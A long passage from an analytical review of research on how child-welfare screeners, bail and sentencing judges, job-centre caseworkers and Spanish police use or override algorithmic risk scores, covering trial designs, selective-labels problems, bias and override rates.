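| Screen in | Screen in | As recorded |
| Screen out | Screen out | As recorded |
| Screen in | Screen out | As recorded |
| Screen out | Screen in | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit |

The last two rows require assumptions. In the third row, the child loses an investigation that really took place, and Grimon and Mills assume that this does no harm. In the fourth, the child gains an investigation, and they assume that it reduces harm by a fixed amount R. With y as the recorded harm and H as the index value of a child with no relevant hospital visits, the assumed harm is

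max(y − R, H).

They then tried a range of values for R, each time applying the same benefit to every child. The assumptions produce a best case for the score, because under them investigations help the children whom the score would add but do nothing for those whom it would drop.

If an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation, which Grimon and Mills consider the realistic range, workers with the tool still did slightly better than this best case, though the difference was not statistically significant. With larger benefits, the two were about equal. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together "would outperform" automation is stronger than this calculation can establish, but the calculation does give good reason to doubt that the score alone would have done much better.

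A second estimate concerns a rule like Allegheny's, under which teams keep their discretion but must investigate the highest scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out without seeing the score, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. A mandatory rule might have helped some of them. Among those screened out by teams that could see the score, later harm was only 0.1 standard deviations above average, so there was much less harm left for the rule to prevent. The difference between the two groups has a p-value of 0.070.

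The third estimate requires fewer assumptions because it counts investigations rather than predicting harm. If the county had ranked children by score, it would have investigated more Hispanic children and more children from low-income families than its workers did.

### Small effects in two other counties

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman ran an earlier randomised trial of a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado, but the pandemic disrupted it. They also assigned the tool by team and day, so a family reported again could switch groups. Grimon and Mills describe a small cut in discussion time and some change in investigation rates, with too little data to detect effects on children.

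In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of discussions about 207 referrals, recorded at 41 meetings during the trial. They found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. A score of 16 led one team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child, and a score of 20 led a team to send an allegation of sexual abuse to colleagues who were already reviewing the family. Only some of the teams had access to the score, so it could not have influenced all 207 decisions.

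Teams welcomed scores that matched their own view and found reasons to discount the rest. When a score surprised them, they usually attributed it to information the model lacked, such as a recent divorce or help the family was already getting. Scores in the middle of the range, such as a 12, which one caseworker called "a very neutral number", gave them little help with a yes-or-no decision.

Some of these explanations were sound, but others were guesses. Workers assumed that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although this tool did not use criminal records. One team attributed a high score to past drinking but had no way to check. Missing information is a good reason to override a score only if the tool really lacks that information, and after three hours of training some workers were still unsure what the tool used.

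Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between the risk score and the decision. Grimon and Mills found almost the same thing in their county, but outcomes there improved. The transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues studied therefore do not show that the tool was useless, and their study had no data on the children's later health.

Whether teams see the score before or after discussing a referral may also matter, though no one has compared the two orders directly. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to reach a view before opening the score. This let the researchers see each team's opinion before the advice, but it also gave the teams a position to defend. In Grimon and Mills's county, teams saw the score before the main deliberation, so it could influence their discussion.

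The largest dataset comes from Haim and Vaithianathan's *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (2026), which studied a large county in the western United States that launched its tool in December 2021. Only morning teams could see the score because of a technical limit, which seems to offer a natural comparison with the afternoon. The tool was associated with fewer investigations of low-risk children and no increase for high-risk ones. The estimated drop for low-risk children shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 9 with added controls. The effects faded over time, even as recorded use of the tool grew.

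This evidence is weaker than its size suggests. The dataset has about 130,000 observations, but the main estimates use 6,845. Haim and Vaithianathan describe comparing how morning and afternoon decisions changed, but acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the two sessions apart before the launch. Morning and afternoon teams also saw different cases. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, but without earlier figures nobody can tell how much of that gap existed before the launch.

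Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the score predicted removals better than the screeners' decisions did, and suggest that relying on it more would improve results. But the model is designed to predict removals, while screeners also have to apply the law to the new allegation and judge whether a visit would help.

These studies are not all independent. The three from Allegheny County use overlapping records, and Eiermann and colleagues studied the same county as the Douglas trial. Grimon and Mills do not name their county, but they distinguish it from Douglas. Haim and Vaithianathan appear to have studied yet another county, since its tool went live 13 months after Grimon and Mills's trial began and its referrals include a much larger share of Black children.

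The tools' developers were involved in these studies to different degrees. Vaithianathan is a co-author of the morning-and-afternoon study. In Grimon and Mills's trial, CSDA supplied the scores and ran the random assignment, which contained a coding error that Grimon and Mills had to correct for in their analysis. The hospital records came from a separate source. Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing the tool they studied.

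### Surveillance and bias

Critics object that these models learn from agency decisions that may have been biased. A model trained on removals from home will repeat any tendency to remove children from some groups too readily. Grimon and Mills answer part of this objection. In their control group, children with higher scores also had more hospital-recorded harm, and the pattern held within the main racial, ethnic and income groups. This shows that the score carries information about danger, but not that a given score means the same danger in every group.

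Another objection is that poorer families leave more records, because using public services creates an entry in a county database and paying for private therapy does not. Allegheny County replied that receiving benefits lowered the score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. A supervisor pointed out that other records, such as those of public mental health care, could still raise the scores of families on benefits. The county dropped benefits data from the second version of its tool in late 2018.

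The tool's effect on racial gaps looks encouraging but is uncertain. In Grimon and Mills's control group, Black children with below-median scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with such scores. With the tool, the rates were similar. But the sample had only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The tool also appeared to halve gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but those changes were not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported a highly significant joint result, which the 2026 version attributes to a software problem.

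Some critics object to the scale of state intrusion into poor and Black families' lives, which they think better accuracy and smaller gaps do not address. The tools have not clearly reduced that intrusion. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the number of investigations stayed about the same, and the tool mainly changed which families were investigated. Allegheny acknowledges in its documentation that an investigation can harm a family, but argues that it can also lead to better services.

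Critics also fear that a score introduced as advice will one day determine the decision. Allegheny County says its tool only supports staff. But Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies consider screening in every referral with a high or very high score by default, and requiring teams to give reasons for any override.

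## Risk assessments in bail decisions

Child-protection teams get a score and have to decide for themselves how to respond to it. In many American courts, a similar score comes with an explicit recommendation to release or detain a person awaiting trial. A judge decides, often within minutes, and can depart from the recommendation.

Bail judges also have a narrower question to answer than social workers do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends). They may not use bail to punish. Researchers can therefore, in principle, check the judges' decisions against that one outcome.

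### From points to a recommendation

A pretrial risk assessment estimates how likely a defendant is to commit misconduct if released. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and algorithms (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), describes most of these tools as simple points systems built with long-established statistics. It cites studies of six pretrial tools, which ranked a defendant who later committed misconduct above one who did not in 64% to 73% of comparisons. Those rates correspond to a d′ of roughly 0.5 to 0.9, on the same assumptions that gave the child-protection score a d′ of about 1.0.

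The mid-Atlantic city began giving judges risk assessments in the mid-2000s. The version that Angelova and colleagues studied, in use from 2016 to early 2020, assigns points for factors such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and probation status. A defendant can receive up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The tool converts each total to a score from 1 to 6, then uses a fixed table to turn the two scores into a recommendation.

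| Recommendation | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Release without conditions | 25% |
| Release with check-ins by phone | 11% |
| Release with check-ins in person | 48% |
| Detain | 16% |

A new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain, whatever the other score. That cut-off is a policy choice.

The judge reads a short report with the recommendation, both scores and the facts behind them. It also contains details that the formula ignores, including the defendant's race and gender, a description of the charges, and an address and telephone number if available. Before the case reaches the judge, a pretrial officer can add aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness. In about 8% of cases the officer advises overriding the algorithm, nearly always in favour of detention. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024), an ethnography of pretrial officers, traces their overrides to personal,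 professional and organisational pressures.

Judges in the city usually decide based on this report before the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes. This is little information for a decision about someone's liberty, but it helps researchers because they can read most of what the judge knew.

### Outcomes that nobody can see

If a judge releases a defendant whom the algorithm would have detained, court records later show whether the defendant committed misconduct. But researchers cannot directly evaluate a decision to detain someone whom the algorithm would have released, because they never see what that person would have done if free. They call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are visible for only some decisions.

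Judges in the city overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. Because the algorithm recommended release far more often, harsh and lenient overrides were about equally common. In roughly half of all overrides, therefore, judges detained the defendant, and no one could observe how the defendant would have behaved if released.

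One way to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released is to assume they would have acted like released defendants with the same score. But a judge may have detained them for a reason the score doesn't include, such as a threat to a witness, so they could be more dangerous than the released defendants. Angelova and colleagues instead considered the two extremes, in which either none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges could be doing worse than the algorithm.

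### Sixty-two judges against the algorithm

The court's rota made a much clearer answer possible. Judges worked in shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. Each judge therefore faced similar defendants on average, yet the strictest released just over 70% of them and the most lenient more than 95%. Outcomes in the most lenient judges' cases show what happens when almost all defendants are released.

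The analysis covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges, and proceeds in three steps.

1. Take all defendants at or below some risk score. For each judge, plot the share released against the misconduct rate among those released, fit a line through the judges, and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates how much misconduct there would be if judges released the whole group.
2. Repeat this for a range of scores. The results form a curve that gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, if it released the lowest-scoring defendants first.
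3. Compare each judge with the point on the curve at that judge's own release rate:

judge's difference = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Holding the release rate fixed separates skill from strictness. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm's designers but agrees with the algorithm about who is riskiest will override many recommendations and still be on the curve, because a judge ends up above it only by choosing the wrong people to release.

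On average, the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under judges than under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. They estimate that 69% did worse than if they had picked the same number of defendants at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The abstract of the version accepted by the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same 90% and 10%.

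The published averages show that detention was poorly targeted. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. Per 1,000 defendants, detaining 170 people therefore reduced cases of misconduct from about 147 to 132. Only about 15 of those 170 people would have committed misconduct if released, so the detained defendants were apparently less risky than the released ones. The 15 is a rough figure, because an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% estimate would change it to 5 or 25.

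The main result holds under several checks. It is similar for missed court dates alone and for new arrests alone. When the researchers weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse. If they extend the lines only as far as the most lenient judge and assume extreme values beyond that point, the share is still at least 87%.

The assumption that judges pursue only the aims the law allows is harder to test. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan, who used data from another court and assumed less about judges' aims. Rambachan could show systematic prediction mistakes for at least 20% of judges. Because this is a minimum, it does not contradict the 90%, but it indicates how much of the higher figure may depend on knowing judges' aims.

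### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for single judges are too noisy to identify the 10%, so Angelova and colleagues separated judges who had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm from the rest. The first group's misconduct rate was 3.5 percentage points above the algorithm's, and the second group's was 1.5 points below. Luck does not seem to explain this difference, since judges' results in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their results in the second half.

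The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for defendants with similar records. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree were not significantly related to which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but this was the only significant result among several characteristics tested, so it could be a coincidence.

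The groups apparently differed in how well they used information that the algorithm lacked. To test this, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. Both groups' predicted decisions would have led to almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The stronger judges' actual decisions were better than their predicted ones, and the weaker judges' were worse.

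Some of these reactions appear in the records. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report does not list a defendant's finances. Under money bail, a risky defendant with savings can go home while a safe one without savings stays in jail. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim.

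Weaker judges also seem to have overreacted to shocking cases. Judges sometimes handled the case of someone arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. A different judge had usually released that person, so the case provided little information about the next defendant. Over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate still fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed. Both estimates have standard errors of 2.2 points, so the difference between the groups is suggestive at best.

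In a survey answered by 28 of the judges, those in the weaker group gave more weight to race when deciding on money bail, while those in the stronger group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. In the court records, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, and the more accurate judges were more likely to do so.

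### A randomised trial with one judge

All 62 judges saw the recommendations, so their records cannot show how they would have decided without them. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how recommendations affect judges' decisions. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores the risks of missing court and of new crime from 1 to 6 and flags a risk of violent crime. A local formula turns these results into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit.

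One judge took part and received the PSA only in even-numbered cases. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. Its main outcome is whether the person committed a new crime, which happened in 25% of cases.

Randomisation gets around the problem of selective labels. Suppose that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and that an unknown number N in each half would commit no new crime after a signature bond. Random assignment makes N about the same in both halves. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these people without the PSA and to 620 with it, the number given cash bail unnecessarily falls from N − 600 to N − 620. The PSA has spared 20 people unnecessary cash bail, whatever the value of N.

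The judge disagreed with the PSA in slightly more than 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, but it did not significantly change the judge's overall error rate, the rate of unnecessary cash bail, or the rate of releases followed by a new crime.

The trial had no group in which the formula made the decision, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed alone. Across that whole range, the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Replacing the formula with Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since surpassed, also led to more unnecessary cash bail.

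These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also searched for the best rule for when to show the judge the PSA. Under that rule, the judge would see the PSA only for defendants with fairly high scores and the violence flag, and the judge's error rate would fall by about one percentage point.

### Why both findings can be right

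The algorithm outperformed nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city but did worse than the judge in Dane County. The most important reason may be that the two studies define "the algorithm alone" differently. Angelova and colleagues used the algorithm to rank defendants but set its release rate to match each judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued, with the algorithm's own threshold. An algorithm that ranks defendants well can still make poor decisions if its threshold is too harsh.

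In this invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would commit a new crime if released without cash bail.

| | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Released, then new crime | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Formula as issued | 40 | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Formula at the judge's rate | 20 | 11 | 16 | 27 |

The formula does better than the judge when both set cash bail at the same rate, but worse at its actual threshold. The ranking also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If a release followed by a new crime does twice as much harm as unnecessary cash bail, the judge's errors add up to 49 units of harm, and the formula's add up to 42 at its actual threshold. In the real data, the judge was clearly preferable if unnecessary cash bail did at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release followed by a new crime. At the lower ratios tested, neither was clearly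 better.

The studies also involved different tools, and the city had developed and tested its tool on its own defendants. The city study counted missed court dates as well as new arrests, and treated people who could not pay bail as detained. The Dane County study classified cash bail as a harsh decision even when the person paid it. It also covered only one judge, a very small sample. If one in ten city judges can beat an algorithm, the Dane County judge may be another who can.

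The trial's finding of no improvement is also consistent with the city's results, because the city's judges might have done just as badly, or even worse, without recommendations. In the Colorado child-protection trial, teams seemed to benefit from a score that they mostly did not follow, so a tool's accuracy alone does not determine how much it helps.

### Whether the trial design hid an effect

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that showing a judge the risk score in alternate cases can mismeasure the tool's effect. The usual analysis assumes that showing the score in one case has no influence on the next. But a judge who sees scores only half the time may give them little weight in order to treat all defendants consistently. The same judge might rely on them much more if they came with every case.

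Their model makes the size of this error explicit. Let ρ be the average difference between the recommended decision and the judge's own, b the judge's basic chance of following the recommendation when they differ, and a the extra chance that comes from seeing it every time. Then

effect when the judge sees half the recommendations = ρ × (b + a/2)

effect when the judge sees all of them = ρ × (b + a)

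The trial underestimates the effect of full use by aρ/2. With ρ = 0.10, b = 0.3 and a = 0.4, it would find that the tool changes decisions by 5 percentage points, when full use would change them by 7. The trial can also overestimate the effect. A judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings will give each one less attention as they become more frequent, so a half-exposed judge will seem more responsive than a fully exposed one. In a third version of the model, the judge loses trust after seeing the tool make mistakes.

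Raji and Liu propose randomising by judge, so that some judges see the tool in every case and others never do. When they simulated several judges with the Dane County data, changing the design altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulated judges behave as the model assumes, so the result shows how much the design could matter but not whether the real judge behaved that way.

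An earlier analysis of the trial tested for influence between cases and found no significant effect. Raji and Liu reply that the test only reshuffled the order of cases. Half of them still came with a score, so the test could not detect a judge reacting to the overall share of cases with scores.

The objection is sound, and a trial with one judge is not enough to resolve it. But it concerns how much the PSA changes decisions, and a larger change is not necessarily an improvement. If the formula's recommendations were too harsh, a judge who followed more of them might have imposed more unnecessary cash bail.

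### Recommendations as protection from blame

Judges usually start receiving scores and recommendations at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies an exception in Kentucky. Court officers there already phoned judges to report each defendant's risk level as low, moderate or high, based on a score from 0 to 24 points. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants, those with fewer than 14 points, without money bail. The scoring did not change, and high-risk defendants got no recommendation. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

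About 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, but before the law judges had released only 32% of all defendants on such terms. Afterwards, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to the trend in high-risk cases. The recommendation thus had some influence, even though judges must still have overridden it in roughly half of these cases.

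For a stricter test, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 ("moderate") with those who scored 14 ("high"), whose predicted risks were nearly the same. Before the law, judges were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be lenient with those who scored 13, partly because "moderate" sounds safer than "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the rate of leniency for defendants who scored 14, which was 16%.

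Another part of the law, which required judges to consider the risk level, may have caused some of that increase. Albright estimates that judges were already doing this in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the remaining effect is 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges hardly needed a tool to identify them as low-risk.

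Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shields judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, the public can see the judge's mistake. Selective labels hide the opposite mistake, because nobody can prove that a detained person would have behaved. In Albright's model, a judge requires money when

P(misconduct if lenient) / P(detention if money is required) > cost of detention / blame for misconduct

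A lenient recommendation reduces the blame because the judge can point to the legislature. This raises the right-hand side, so the defendant has to look riskier before the judge requires money bail. If the recommendation halved the blame, the required ratio would double.

The same logic can discourage lenient overrides. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

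The Kentucky figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. Judges may also have deferred to the legislature's wishes or preferred not to give a reason, and either would produce the same pattern. But the figures make it quite unlikely that recommendations influence judges only by giving them new information about risk.

Judges also differed in how closely they followed the recommendation. In another version of the paper, Albright reports that these differences widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

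### Sentencing in Virginia

Judges may lawfully pursue several aims at sentencing, including punishment and deterrence, so an override is even weaker evidence of how well they predict. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk people convicted of felonies away from prison and jail. Judges overrode 57% of the recommendations to divert and 27% of those against it. They changed their sentencing in response to the tool, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

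Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, while Black defendants received longer ones. They suggest that bias may explain the racial difference, though relevant facts missing from the data could also contribute. Leniency based on age can be lawful. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but a judge may also consider them less to blame, and a tool that predicts only reoffending does not account for that.

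Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert. Fewer people would have gone to prison or jail and sentences would have been shorter, with slightly more reoffending. They had to assume that people in custody would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons for locking up the people they did, the true increase in reoffending would be larger. In practice, judges came to rely on the tool less over time.

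## Job centres, police and immigration officers in Europe

European officials who use tools like the American risk assessments differ greatly in how often they reject the output. Polish job-centre clerks almost never changed it, while Swedish caseworkers rejected more than half of the recommendations to put someone on a programme. Part of the difference may come from how difficult it is to override the tool, which can take anything from a click to a committee's approval. Sweden's is the only one of the four systems described here with a good measurement of whether overrides helped.

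### Three profiles for the unemployed in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, each item of data received a score from 0 to 8, and the final calculation determined the profile. Most of the judgement involved choosing from fixed lists. HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute, describes one question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, that had 22 possible answers.

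The profile determined what kinds of help a person could apply for. About 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be in profile III, which reduced their chances of getting help.

Clerks could change the profile but reportedly did so in well under 1% of cases. Suggested reasons include lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. HIIG adds that the rules made a profile difficult to change.

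Clerks overrode fewer than one profile in a hundred, even though 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to the government's own evaluation. If 10% of profiles were wrong, more than nine-tenths of those errors remained, even if every override was right.

The override rate may understate the clerks' influence. A clerk could change the score by choosing a different answer from the list of 22 before the computer produced a profile, and the statistics would not record an override. The job centres' opinions of the tool also do not show whether the profiles, or the rare changes to them, were right.

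The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, used statistics from 100 labour offices and interviews with officials and unemployed people to argue for a right to appeal against the profile. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* explains that the law provided for three profiles with different services but said little else, and left out how the tool worked. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the law in the Constitutional Court, mainly on the grounds that parliament itself should have specified which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018, and its ruling led to the end of the system. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether clerks were really deciding anything.

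### Swedish caseworkers and their reasons

Sweden's Public Employment Service gives its caseworkers similar recommendations but more freedom to reject them. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analyses 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers in 2022.

The algorithm used 26 facts about each jobseeker, including age, education, past unemployment and conditions in their postcode area, to predict whether they would find work within six months without help. It turned the prediction into a score and then into one of three recommendations: independent job search, job search assistance from a private provider, or intensive support such as training. Caseworkers saw only the recommendation, so they could not tell a borderline case from a clear one. They met the jobseeker remotely and asked a set of standard questions. If an answer revealed an error in the data, they could correct it and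 run the algorithm again.

The tool was not very accurate. The employment service reported that the tool classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. Its training data were also incomplete. In a manual check, 20–25% of case files contained a job or course of study that was missing from the service's registers.

The requirements for an override depended on the change a caseworker wanted to make. Caseworkers who rejected a recommendation for job search assistance had to record a reason. They needed approval from a committee to give that assistance to someone for whom the algorithm had recommended something else. They could make other changes freely.

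On average, caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. They overrode 53.7% of recommendations for a programme and 9.3% of recommendations to search for work independently. But the algorithm recommended independent search for about 91% of people, so most overrides were of that recommendation. Caseworkers put roughly 11,000 people on a programme when the algorithm had recommended independent search, and did not place about 6,500 people for whom it had recommended a programme.

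The 53.7% may be somewhat too high. The records did not directly show what the caseworker had decided, so Rambjer inferred some decisions from what happened next. If someone recommended for intensive support did not start a programme within three months or go to a local office, Rambjer counted this as an override, although the caseworker may have accepted the recommendation and the programme never begun.

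### Need and benefit can point to different people

An algorithm that predicted misconduct perfectly would also show which defendants it is most useful to detain, because detaining the riskiest people prevents the most misconduct. But the people least likely to find a job may not be the ones an employment programme helps most. Sweden's government wants both to help those in greatest need and to raise employment, and these goals may favour different people.

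Let y₀ be a person's chance of finding work alone and y₁ the chance with a programme. Rambjer represents the value of giving that person a place as

value = α × (1 − y₀) + (1 − α) × (y₁ − y₀)

Here 1 − y₀ is the person's need, y₁ − y₀ is the benefit of the programme, and α is the weight on need, from 0 to 1. Suppose a programme would raise Anna's chance of finding work from 20% to 25% and Erik's from 50% to 65%. Anna's need is greater, but Erik would gain three times as much. With equal weights, a place is worth 0.425 for Anna and 0.325 for Erik, so Anna should get it. Erik should get the place if α is below 0.25.

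The algorithm estimates only a person's chance of finding work without help. A caseworker who could tell that Erik would benefit more from help might have good reason to override it, even if its prediction was perfect.

Rambjer tested both aims. Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so Rambjer could reuse the method that Angelova and colleagues applied to bail judges. If a caseworker and the algorithm leave the same share of people to search alone, whichever group finds more jobs must contain fewer people who needed a programme.

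By this test, caseworkers were worse than the algorithm at targeting need. Among the people they left to search alone, the share who found full-time work within six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen that group. Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, although 71% did better than random selection.

The service's own policy weakened the targeting nearly as much. It required a higher score to recommend independent job search for people who had been unemployed longer. This moved places away from newer jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment. Ranking people by the original score would have beaten random selection by 2.8 points, but the service's cut-offs reduced that advantage to 1.8. Some of this loss may have been deliberate, since helping people who are already long-term unemployed is an official aim.

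Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to meet caseworkers with high and low override rates. Relative to no overrides, the average override rate lowered full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. Total employment should have risen if caseworkers were giving up some targeting by need to help the people who would benefit most. After 12 months the estimated drop in full-time employment was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, though total earnings over the year were still about 3% lower.

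People on a programme may have less time to look for work, which could explain an early drop. But most of the six-month effect came from which people caseworkers put on programmes rather than how many. Twelve months may be too short for the benefits of training to appear. The comparison also assumes that caseworkers who frequently override recommendations don't differ from others in other ways that affect employment, such as skill in choosing among programmes. Rambjer found no significant link between that skill and the override rate.

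### What the recorded reasons reveal

Caseworkers had to explain why they rejected job search assistance, so Rambjer could compare their reasons with what happened to the jobseekers. The benchmark is an estimate that 55.6% of all jobseekers in the study would find full-time work within six months if everyone searched alone.

| Reason for choosing independent search instead | Cases | Employment rate compared with benchmark |
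|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| On a company's board | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Jobseeker declined the programme | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

When caseworkers said someone had a good chance of finding work, they were right more often than random guessing would be. The comparison is rough, because people recommended for job search assistance may have had better or worse prospects than the average jobseeker. Still, it suggests that poor prediction does not fully explain the weaker targeting.

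Many of the other overrides applied rules that were not part of the algorithm. The service's criteria exclude people on a company's board and people already receiving help from a transition organisation, which employers and unions fund to support workers who lose their jobs. Few of these people found work quickly, so leaving them to search alone counts as poor targeting by need even when the caseworker followed the criteria.

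The 195 cases in which the jobseeker declined are harder to defend. Only about 24% of these people found full-time work within six months. Caseworkers are supposed to consider a jobseeker's wishes, but they can insist on a programme, and a refusal can lead to a benefit sanction.

The better caseworkers overrode the algorithm less often than the rest and left more people to look for work on their own. They were neither more experienced nor better paid.

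Caseworkers also narrowed the algorithm's gap between immigrants and natives, much as staff in Allegheny County narrowed the racial gap in investigations. The algorithm recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, while caseworkers assigned one to 15.3% and 12.7%. Rambjer considers the algorithm biased against natives, because the gap in its recommendations was much wider than the gap in job prospects. This conclusion relies on one standard of fairness, under which a group with half the employment rate should get programmes twice as often.

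Caseworkers closed most of the gap by giving more places to natives, not by taking places from immigrants. Overrides lowered natives' employment after six months and had no clear effect on immigrants' employment.

These results concern an algorithm that the service replaced in April 2023. The new one classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly and shows caseworkers which facts mattered most to its prediction. Caseworkers can now override it in any direction without a committee's approval. The 2022 data predate the new algorithm, so they cannot show whether the extra information has improved overrides.

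### Rating the danger from a violent partner in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. Officers ask her a series of questions and enter the answers into the software, which calculates a risk level that determines her protection. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge, describes a "simple algorithm" that gives more weight to answers that research has linked to repeat violence. He declined to disclose the formula.

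At the lowest risk levels, police check on the woman discreetly from time to time, while at the highest their measures include giving her an alarm button. Officers can raise the level if they think the danger is greater, but a 2014 study found that they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the same percentage that officers are leaving the decision to an algorithm. Eticas, which audits algorithms, had offered Spain's interior ministry a free, confidential audit from 2018 onwards, but the ministry did not accept. Eticas therefore worked from outside, using reverse engineering and interviews with women who had been through the system. Only 35% of the women knew their risk score, and those who did not could hardly tell the police that it was too low.

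On its own, a 95% acceptance rate is weak evidence of rubber-stamping. The audit's more worrying finding is that officers, who raised the risk in about 5% of cases, did so less often when they felt overworked. A woman's danger does not fall because the police are busy, so this suggests that some officers skipped changes they would otherwise have made. However, the sample was not representative, and the finding needs to be tested on the full police records.

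Leaving a woman underprotected does far more harm than protecting her needlessly, so by the earlier rule for comparing harms, officers should raise a rating even if there is only a small chance that it is too low. Whether they should have raised more than 5% of ratings depends on how many women's risk the software rated too low and how well officers could recognise those women.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports on a judicial review of the killings of 98 women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

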